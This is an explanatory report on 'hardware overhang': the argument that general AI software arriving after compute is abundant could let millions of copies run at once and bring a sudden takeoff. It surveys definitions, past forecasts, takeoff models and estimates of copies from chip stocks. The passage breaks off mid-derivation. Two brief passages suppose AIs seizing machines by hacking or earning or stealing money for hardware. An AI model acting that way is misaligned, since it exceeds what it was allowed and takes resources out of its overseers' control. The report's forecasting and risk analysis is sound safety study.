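# Hardware overhang: what happens if the algorithm for general AI is found after computing power has become abundant

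## What a hardware overhang is

A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough computing hardware to run a great many copies of a powerful AI already exists when someone first develops the software for it. Suppose that a researcher today finds a program that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and that each copy needs a single graphics card, or GPU. GPUs are chips that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, and most AI now runs on them or their descendants. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 16 million H100s, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. There would already be enough hardware to run a million copies of the researcher's program.

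AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a group that studies how AI may develop, defines an overhang as a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. As soon as one powerful AI exists in that situation, a large number probably do. The page also describes the opposite order, in which developers finish the software while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI is then expensive too, and therefore rare. If the researcher's program needed a hundred thousand cards instead of one, the world would be much closer to this second case.

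In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described a "computing overhang". They imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time someone finds them, cheap hardware is so plentiful that AIs copied across it soon outnumber people. They added that such minds might also run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. An owner of spare hardware can often choose between more copies and faster copies, so this report counts a copy as one instance of the AI running at roughly human speed. The overhang refers only to the quantity of hardware, and the claim that many copies would bring a sudden change is a further argument, which Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made in 2010.

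### Rival uses of the term

In *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman reported that friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. The most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman rightly thought this concept useless, because with arbitrarily good algorithms very little hardware would be enough. A claim about sufficient hardware is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the algorithms. The AI Impacts definition does this by referring to the software that people actually develop first, however clumsy, and how many copies of it existing hardware could run.

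Other writers use the term to mean that current algorithms make poor use of hardware. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, defined it as sufficient compute with suboptimal algorithms, and measured the gap in chess by testing how a modern program would play on old machines. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Computing Overhang* starts from the same idea and gives an example from production planning, where solving a benchmark problem became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. In this sense, an overhang is the factor by which better algorithms would improve performance on the same hardware, and the term applies to chess and production planning as well as to AGI.

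The wiki entry then moves from the multiplier to the many copies of an AGI, but either can occur without the other. A large improvement in algorithms is one way to get a hardware overhang, since machines that could run one copy before the improvement could run a thousand after it. But an overhang could also occur with an inefficient AGI program, if there were already enough chips to run millions of copies. And today's methods could be a thousand times worse than the best possible ones even if the best possible AGI needed more hardware than anyone had.

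Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) describes an overhang of money rather than hardware. Published soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, it argues that the large technology companies could already afford models a hundred times bigger but had not chosen to pay for them. By Jones's figures, however, the chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter, so several companies attempting a hundredfold increase at once could have used up the supply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses a related meaning common in debates about pausing AI, namely the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by scaling up training, if they wanted to and were allowed to. It measures this in factors of ten of training compute, not in numbers of copies.

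From here on, "hardware overhang" is used only in the AI Impacts sense, meaning that when the software for general AI first appears, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it. "Compute overhang" and "computing overhang" mean the same thing.

### Operations, training and inference

"Compute" means both an amount of computation and the power to do it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, according to an estimate that a reader cited in the comments under Jones's essay. An H100 card can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 8-bit number format that much AI work now uses. At that rated peak, one card would need about five years for the job and ten thousand cards would need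 between four and five hours, though in practice cards run well below their peak.

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a plain count of them is not very informative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specification.

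A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training.

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. By a standard rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two FLOP for every parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on one token takes about six, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy mainly because it involves so many more tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024). A copy that writes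 40 tokens a second produces about 1.26 billion in a year. Since each training token takes three times as much computation, training the model took as much as one copy would use in roughly 36,000 years of continuous writing.

Developers compress that work into weeks or months by using very many chips at once, and the chips are still there when training ends. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while one instance of the finished model occupies a few dozen. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because one instance can serve many streams of work at once. The pseudonymous devrandom estimated how many copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could run on Meta's training cluster. The cluster had about 24,000 H100s, each able to produce about 2,000 tokens a second, so at 40 tokens a second per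 copy it could run 1.2 million copies. devrandom assumes the same ratio would hold for an AGI, but nobody has shown that it would.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, concluded in a comment on Jones's essay that anyone with the hardware to create an AGI by training a neural network already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. If that is right, training a neural network is a hard way to arrive at AI Impacts' opposite case, a single expensive machine. Branwen also noted that this gap between the computing power needed for training and for running is specific to neural networks and does not hold for many other ways of building AI, particularly those in which learning and running are less distinct.

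The gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it also varies. Developers who enlarge a model usually enlarge its training data in proportion, so a model three times the size takes about nine times as much compute to train and three times as much to run. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* assumes this squared relation, under which a hundredfold increase in training compute lets the training hardware run ten times as many copies. Other techniques narrow the gap. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more compute on each task, so the same chips serve fewer copies, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out. Epoch AI suggests, with a good deal of uncertainty, that developers can cut training compute about tenfold by using about ten times as much compute to run the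 model, and that this tradeoff works only over a few factors of ten.

### Price, budget and stock

The size of an overhang is some quantity of compute divided by the compute that one copy of the AI needs. Three quantities could be the numerator, and they can differ enormously.

One is the price of compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million that year. That works out at roughly two dollars an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price, the one-card AGI would undercut almost any office worker in a rich country, and a firm with a million dollars a month could keep nearly 700 copies running day and night. Price determines whether a copy is worth running, but the price before a discovery is a poor guide to the price after it. AI chips have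 been giving about 30% more computing per dollar each year, yet the rent for an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much of it. If every card could suddenly do a professional's job, rents would presumably rise much further, so two dollars an hour is a fair guess for the first thousand copies but not for the ten-millionth.

Another candidate is the largest budget of any single project, measured in dollars or in chips it can use at will. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple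 what it spent the year before. If OpenAI found the one-card program, it could run over a million copies without anyone's permission, but it would have to stop all its other work. About half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training of models. A university group that found the same program might be able to run a few hundred copies.

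The remaining candidate is the world's compute stock, all the AI hardware installed at a given time. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The figure of 16 million in operation assumes a three-month delay between sale and use; a six-month delay lowers it to 12 million. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and another year of growth by a factor of two to three would bring the total sold to between 40 and 60 million by the end of 2026. These estimates cover only specialised AI chips from five large designers. They exclude the world's gaming cards, laptops and phones, which may add little useful compute. Hippke observes that if AGI depends on a special type of chip, or on large amounts of memory, older machines will not help and the overhang will shrink until factories have made more of the right kind.

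All of these measures give an overhang for the one-card program, but the choice among them matters a great deal if a copy needs a hundred thousand cards. The stock of late 2025 could then run 160 copies and OpenAI's share of it 17, which might still count as many if each could do the work of a whole laboratory. Measured by price, there would be no overhang, because a copy would cost $200,000 an hour and nobody would pay that for a job one human could do.

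Nearly all of those chips are already in use, running chatbots, choosing advertisements or training other models. They still count under the AI Impacts definition, which requires only that someone could divert them, whether by renting them, buying them, persuading their owners or breaking in. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most decisions to divert chips would be theirs.

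## Why software that arrives late could mean a sudden takeoff

### The hardware argument

Several early forecasters of human-level AI estimated how much computation a human brain performs, extended the trend in computer prices until a machine of that power became cheap, and expected human-level AI soon afterwards. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected that much computing power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and thought humanlike robots would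 then make economic sense.

An obvious difficulty was that computers had been getting faster for decades without becoming much more intelligent. Moravec blamed a lack of money in AI laboratories. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. In 1990 their programs still ran at roughly a million instructions a second. During the 1990s the speed available to AI programs began doubling every year, and machines started to read print, transcribe speech and drive long distances.

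The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) made a similar forecast from a slower trend. He guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and that the price would halve about every four years. He thought researchers also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the most critical bottleneck and put anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. On his trend, hardware would become almost 5,000 times cheaper between the earliest and latest of those dates, so whoever completed the theory might be able to buy one machine or thousands, depending on when they finished.

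Critics of the hardware argument, among them Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers, replied that someone with a fast computer would still need to know what program to run on it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had gone further in the 1970s. He thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed several major theoretical breakthroughs, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. If McCarthy was right, an overhang has been growing for fifty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered the critics in Edge's *One Half an Argument* by pointing out that brain scanning was also improving exponentially. He expected it to supply much of the missing knowledge.

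Past forecasts do not settle the dispute. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec suggested that machines might equal humans within about a decade. They did not, but he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that nobody funded. His estimate of the computing power needed also rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, accepted the critics' point but drew a different conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected that developing the software would involve many false starts and much experimentation, so self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain.

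### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, restated the hardware argument in two steps. First, continued progress will make it cheap to buy more processing power than a brain has within several decades. Second, once that power is cheap, someone will probably write the software within another two decades. Together these steps imply human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side's view implied about the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Here, a takeoff is sudden if it lasts months or less and gradual if it lasts years.

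Sandberg (2010) gave the gist of their talk in *Why early singularities are softer*, and the argument comes to this:

1. An AI becomes more effective as its owners give it more hardware, because they can run it faster, make it bigger or run more copies. More hardware at the start therefore means a bigger and faster takeoff.
2. Human-level AI needs both affordable hardware and the right software, and one of them will be the last to arrive.
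3. If hardware arrives last (the hardware-limited case), the first AI will appear as soon as some project can just about afford to run it, probably on one of the largest computers in the world. Little computing power is left over for more copies, and the takeoff can go no faster than the supply of new hardware.
4. If software arrives last (the software-limited case), hardware has gone on improving in the meantime. On the day the program works, its owners can run many copies of it, or very fast ones, and the takeoff can be sudden.

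An optimist about software should therefore expect AI early, followed by growth that at first only keeps pace with Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to double in capacity every two years or less. A pessimist should expect AI late and a very sharp takeoff. Sandberg concluded that it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". This makes a distant date less reassuring. After decades of disappointing results, few governments or companies would still be taking precautions against a breakthrough, and Sandberg thought they would have little incentive to do so.

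Sandberg leaned towards the view that software, rather than hardware, limits progress in AI. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so that 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten years. The same bottleneck might also slow a large population of AIs doing research, in which case running many copies would be less likely to cause a sudden takeoff.

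### How many copies a delay buys

The build-up of an overhang is compound growth. Suppose that a project can just afford the hardware for one copy, that the compute it can afford then grows by a factor g every year, and that the algorithm arrives d years later. The number of copies it can run on that day is

N = gᵈ

If affordable compute doubles every 18 months, it grows about 59% a year, and a ten-year delay gives about 100 copies of the AI. If it grows 30% a year, as AI chips' performance per dollar has lately done, the same delay gives about 14 copies.

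Both rates describe price-performance, or how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing much faster because buyers also spend more every year. The stock tripled in 2025, with better price-performance contributing a factor of about 1.3 and higher spending a factor of about 2.3.

| Yearly growth | Copies after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Delay needed for a million copies |
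|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4 | 14 | 190 | 53 years |
| Doubling every 18 months | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 30 years |
| Tripling | 243 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion | 13 years |

The bottom row is realistic only for short delays. Tripling the stock every year for ten years while price-performance improves by 30% a year would require spending to rise about 4,000-fold. Tripling is more believable over three years, and would still provide 27 copies, compared with 2 from price-performance alone. Growth of the stock also depends partly on progress in AI software. Moravec could assume that people would keep buying faster computers whether or not AI worked. Much of today's spending on AI chips relies on AI products selling well, so a long disappointment in AI research would probably slow the build-up of the overhang as well.

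The formula also gives only the number of copies one project can afford. If a thousand firms could each afford one copy before the delay began, there was already enough hardware for a thousand copies. The worldwide total after the delay is that starting number multiplied by gᵈ.

The delay is hard to measure because nobody knows how much hardware a copy needs until the program exists. Forecasters have used the brain as a stand-in. Grace (2015) combined hardware prices with several published estimates of the brain's computation to estimate when brain-scale hardware would cost less than a worker paid $100 an hour. On Moravec's estimate, that had happened in about 2009. On three estimates for simulating a brain at different levels of detail, it would happen in 2027, 2043 or 2055. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware was already available at human cost, a 45% chance that it would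 arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. So d could already be 17 years, or it could still be negative, which is the hardware-limited case.

Even supporters of the hardware argument allow up to two decades for writing the software once the hardware is cheap, which leaves room for a large overhang. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a project that could afford to run one copy at the start of that period could afford 10,000 at the end. Software optimists and pessimists therefore differ only in degree, and even a fairly optimistic forecast can imply many copies running on the first day.

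Solomonoff's paper contains a small model that shows how cheaper hardware would also speed up what happens next. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AIs, with the human community set at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set at 1 to begin with, and let R be yearly spending on AI computers, measured by the fraction of a whole human community it would buy at the starting price. Then

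dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes buying more AI scientists. In the second, hardware improves in proportion to the number of scientists, with A chosen so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. More scientists make hardware cheaper, which buys more scientists. Solomonoff assumed that 10,000 brain-scale machines, about enough to match the human community, would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year on them makes R equal to 0.1, and c becomes infinite after about 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations had broken down, but still thought hundredfold growth in those years was very likely.

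Solomonoff did not calculate how a late discovery would change this result, but his equations can be used to do so. If the algorithm comes 13 years later, hardware is ten times cheaper, the same $10 million makes R equal to 1, and the time falls to under five years. Another 13 years of delay cuts it to about a year and a half. Counting the hardware already installed, which the model leaves out, would shorten these times further. However, the model also assumes that scientists speed up hardware progress in direct proportion to their numbers, which may greatly overstate their effect.

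### Later versions of the argument

Nick Bostrom, who did the most to make the overhang well known, at first emphasized hardware. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. By 2010 the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked, emphasized software instead. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight.

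In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Bostrom cited Shulman and Sandberg for the claim that, if AI is software-limited, there may be enough hardware by the time the software exists "to run AI's at far more than human speeds". They added that digital minds can "expand to fill the available hardware base" because making another one only requires copying software. Their owners can buy hardware until one more AI would earn less than its computing costs, a stopping point that Sandberg's account lacked. The AIs might also take over more machines by hacking. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser developed the outline into a book chapter in 2012.

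Two years later, Muehlhauser and Bostrom described a computing overhang and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to design AI, as two separate reasons to expect a sudden transition. Many copies of an AI that never improved could still change the world quickly, and a single AI could in principle improve itself without any spare hardware.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the overhang a place in a general account of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, gives his basic equation:

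rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given effort. If a project can make its AI many times more capable by buying more machines, recalcitrance is low just when success is attracting new money and researchers. Bostrom also described a similar surplus of content, since an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet. He concluded that a takeoff lasting between minutes and a few years was likely, and that a slower one was possible. *Superintelligence 27* reports that in a later chapter he judged faster hardware progress to be bad for humanity on balance.

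### Would an early takeoff really be gradual?

The weakest part of Shulman and Sandberg's argument is the claim that a hardware-limited AI would leave its makers little computing power to spare. Moravec, whose forecast treated hardware as the limit about as much as any did, expected the opposite. He thought nobody would use a rare twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one human when real humans were plentiful, so AI researchers would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000. If that had happened, a supercomputer's budget would have bought 20,000 copies by the time the first one worked. Grace found this hard to believe, because a $1,000 artificial brain working a 40-hour week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that, so someone would surely build one by the time it cost a million dollars. Today's AI budgets, in the tens of billions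 of dollars, suggest that Grace was right about investors' willingness to pay.

Training is a more serious problem. Sandberg assumes that the first AI just fits on its makers' largest computer, which is reasonable if running the program takes the most computing power. A neural network takes more computing power to train than to run, so Branwen's point about spare hardware applies even if the makers started training as soon as they had enough hardware. Solomonoff had already noted that training a very intelligent machine would be expensive and that copying what it had learned to the next one would cost very little. Moravec had imagined factory supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the processors inside the robots they trained.

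The takeoff also might not have to wait for more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds it plausible that if AI systems could do all AI research, better software alone would bring faster and faster progress, even with a fixed amount of hardware. An early takeoff could therefore be sudden too.

### Must the algorithm arrive whole?

Shulman and Sandberg's other conclusion, that a late takeoff would be sharp, depends on how the software improves. The leading project can run B/c copies of an AI, where B is the compute it can afford and c is the compute one copy needs. B rises every year, and each improvement in the algorithm lowers c. If the improvements are small, B/c rises gradually, and the first human-level AI is a single copy that needs all the compute the project can afford, however many decades the research has taken. If B and the efficiency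 of the algorithm both triple every year, the project can run 9 copies after one year and 81 after two. That growth is rapid but allows some time to react.

A takeoff can therefore be both late and fairly smooth if the late software arrives in small steps. A large overhang on the first day requires either a gap between training and running costs or one big step, such as a discovery that lowers c from ten times the most anyone can afford to a thousandth of that limit.

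Readers of Bostrom's chapter raised a related objection in the comments under *Superintelligence 6*. One thought it odd that a project would reach human level using very little hardware when hardware was cheap and could partly substitute for good software. Its programmers would surely have tried giving earlier, weaker versions more hardware to improve them. Similarly, a machine able to read very fast would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. On this view, the weaker versions use up the spare resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later developed this idea into a general argument for gradual takeoff.

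Another commenter offered two replies. The first was that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that nothing works until all of it does. For example, machines below a certain level might not be able to read at all. But then most of the suddenness would come from the jump in the algorithm, and someone would still have to explain why there would be a jump. The second reply was that a human-level AI can earn or steal money for hardware that its makers could never have afforded. This could matter a great deal for a small team with little money, but much less for a project with a government's budget.

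The economist Robin Hanson thinks the sudden scenario requires something close to the basement project. In a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), he describes a small team, with tiny resources on a global scale, that finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. Hanson doubts that innovations come in such large pieces. The size of the final step may therefore matter more than the length of the delay, but the formula gᵈ includes only the delay. It gives the size of the overhang if the whole algorithm arrives at once, and overstates it if the algorithm arrives in parts.

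### Does cheap hardware shorten the wait?

The formula also treats g and d as independent, although cheaper hardware may help researchers find the algorithm sooner. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) lists several links between hardware and software. Faster machines let an existing algorithm perform better or do the same task more quickly, and new software lets researchers spread a task over more machines. Most important here, cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same amount of time, which speeds up the search for the algorithm.

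The size of the overhang depends on how much cheaper hardware helps researchers find the algorithm, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a project can just afford to run one copy of the AI, that affordable compute doubles every 18 months, and that researchers have a 1% chance per year of finding the algorithm. If cheaper hardware doesn't help them search, they need 69 years to have a 50% chance of success, and compute will have doubled 46 times by then. If their yearly chance doubles whenever compute doubles, they reach a 50% chance in about seven and a half years, when the project can run about 33 copies. If their yearly chance grows with the square root of compute, they reach it in about 12 years, when the project can run about 290 copies.

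The evidence suggests that progress in AI software depends partly on hardware. Moravec's history of laboratories short of computing power supports a strong link, since many ideas that had looked unpromising at a million instructions a second began to work in the 1990s. Brundage's more recent example is deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which faster processors made practical. Sandberg, however, found the link between hardware and AI performance fairly weak in many areas, and the billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had plainly not made the search for general AI a billion times faster. An overhang built up over many decades is most plausible if the missing idea is, as McCarthy expected, a theoretical insight that more experiments would do little to help researchers reach.

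## How many copies existing hardware could run

The formula gᵈ starts from a day when a project can afford exactly one copy, and nobody knows whether that day has passed. An actual number of copies requires an estimate of the hardware itself:

copies = usable share of the compute stock × total FLOP/s of the stock ÷ FLOP/s per copy

The number of copies that existing hardware could run is uncertain mainly because serious estimates of the computing power one copy needs vary by a factor of ten thousand or more. Estimates of the total computing power available vary by only a factor of two or so.

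### The compute stock at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation is now a year old. At about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those chips had a combined peak of 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI data note from November 2026, Li estimated that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be in operation by the end of 2026. The calculations below use 40 million, or 8 × 10²² FLOP/s.

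This is an extrapolation, but recent sales fit it. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, an eighth of all the capacity that was running at the start of the year. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and one more year of growth at Li's rate would reach it.

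### What one copy needs

The human brain is again the stand-in for an AGI. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and an average synapse carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

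Another method, which Moravec used with the retina, takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scales up from the computing power the machine needs. Carlsmith trusted it less, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing or whether the retina is typical of the rest of the brain. A third method uses the fact that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how much computing that erases bits it can do. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, starts from how much information moves around inside the brain.

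Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures assume the right software, and they are of little use for predicting how inefficient the first working program will be.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might use the brain's learning principles, argued for a lower figure. He thought 10¹⁴ was a much better count of synapses than 10¹⁵, preferred the lower signalling rate, and saw no need for more than 1 FLOP per signal. He then divided by a further large factor, perhaps 100, because running the brain's algorithm directly would take less computation than simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator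 multiplying them. Byrnes therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale in 2023, can do about that much, and he gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with such a card would be enough.

Computer chess is also an argument for low estimates of the computation general AI needs. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano's 2018 remark that a computer can play chess much better than any human with far less computation than an insect's brain. Human brains did not evolve to do science any more than to play chess, so a machine built for science might also need less computation than a human brain. As Christiano said, nobody knows how much less.

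Byrnes's estimate is for an AGI three years after the method has become widely known, when programmers have had time to remove the waste, whereas the overhang depends on the first version. Byrnes thought the most likely way for the estimate to be wrong by a factor of a thousand was that researchers would miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and make up for it with brute force. At the time, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. Byrnes suspected that some of them were picturing a much larger language model, and that the site's test for human-level AI was far easier to pass than his own standard, the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann.

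### Memory and the hardware lottery

All of these figures measure only arithmetic, but a chip can also be limited by how much memory it has or how fast it can move data. Carlsmith assumed in his estimates that neither is a problem, though he warned that both often are. In 2022 a leading GPU could do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, according to a passage by Jacob Cannell that Byrnes quotes. Such a chip runs at full speed only if it does about a thousand operations for every byte it fetches.

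All the copies of a language model on a group of chips use the same parameters, so the chips can fetch a parameter once and apply it to hundreds of copies. Brains don't share parameters this way. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals a second for the brain but objected that they are very sparse, since only a small fraction of synapses is active at any moment. A program that followed each signal separately might fetch at least one byte per signal. That would be at least 10¹⁴ bytes a second, the full memory traffic of a hundred RTX 4090s, even though one card could do the arithmetic.

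Memory could be an even tighter limit. Byrnes estimated that an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes if it had to store something for every synapse. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can do as much arithmetic as about 180 H100s, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The world's AI hardware is equivalent to about 220,000 such racks, so it could hold only 30,000 to 300,000 copies if each had its own memory. If arithmetic were the only limit, the same hardware could run 80 million copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

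Byrnes replied that the brain stores information very inefficiently in its synapses. Comparing it with language models, he guessed that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of information, which an RTX 4090 can read a hundred times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books. One rack could still hold about 130 separate memories of that size. Cannell remained unconvinced and thought training an AGI would take about a thousand GPUs, because of the memory it needs rather than the arithmetic.

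The number of copies therefore depends heavily on whether the new algorithm suits chips designed for the old one. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the phrase "hardware lottery" for the way a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what current neural networks need. An algorithm that used each byte only once would run on them at about a thousandth of their rated speed. Epoch AI notes that converting computing power into H100-equivalents is most accurate for training models, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and less accurate for other uses.

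However, the lottery also makes a very bad fit between algorithm and hardware less likely. Researchers can only test ideas on the machines they have, and an algorithm that runs at a thousandth of the normal speed will usually look like a failure. The first AGI program will therefore probably run tolerably well on existing chips. This reasoning is weaker for an algorithm derived from pure theory, which is also the kind of discovery most likely to leave a large overhang.

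### Low, middle and high counts

The usable share in the formula is the fraction of the world's chips that the AI's owners can obtain, multiplied by the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the program achieves. For the second fraction, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared a theoretical model of language-model serving with 111 real test runs. The model fit the runs best with chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

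| Case | Share of chips obtained | Share of rated speed reached | FLOP/s per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 10% | 10¹⁷ | 800 |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 10¹⁵ | 4 million |
| High | 50% | 65% | 10¹⁴ | 260 million |

One per cent of the stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than the largest known data centre holds. OpenAI was using about ten per cent at the end of 2025. Using half would require several of the largest cloud companies to cooperate.

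In the middle case, one H100 runs one copy. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so that site alone could run about 700,000 copies. If the algorithm suited the chips so badly that they ran at a thousandth of their rated speed, the middle-case total would fall from 4 million copies to 8,000.

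The high count is 325,000 times the low one. Of that gap, a factor of 1,000 comes from the computing power each copy needs, 50 from the share of chips, and 6.5 from the speed those chips reach. Better statistics about chips would therefore narrow the range only a little. Even the low case, which combines pessimistic values for all three inputs, is well above one copy. There would be no overhang on the present stock only if the first AGI needed something like 10²⁰ FLOP/s, far above what the brain comparison suggests is enough, or ran extremely badly on existing chips.

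### Counting from the training run

For systems like language models, one can estimate the number of copies by starting from the hardware that trained the model, without estimating the brain's computing power.

Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, T the length of the training run in seconds, and s the number of tokens a second that one copy writes. Training takes about 6ND operations, so during the run the cluster works at 6ND/T FLOP/s. One copy writing s tokens a second needs 2Ns FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives

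copies = 3D / (T × s)

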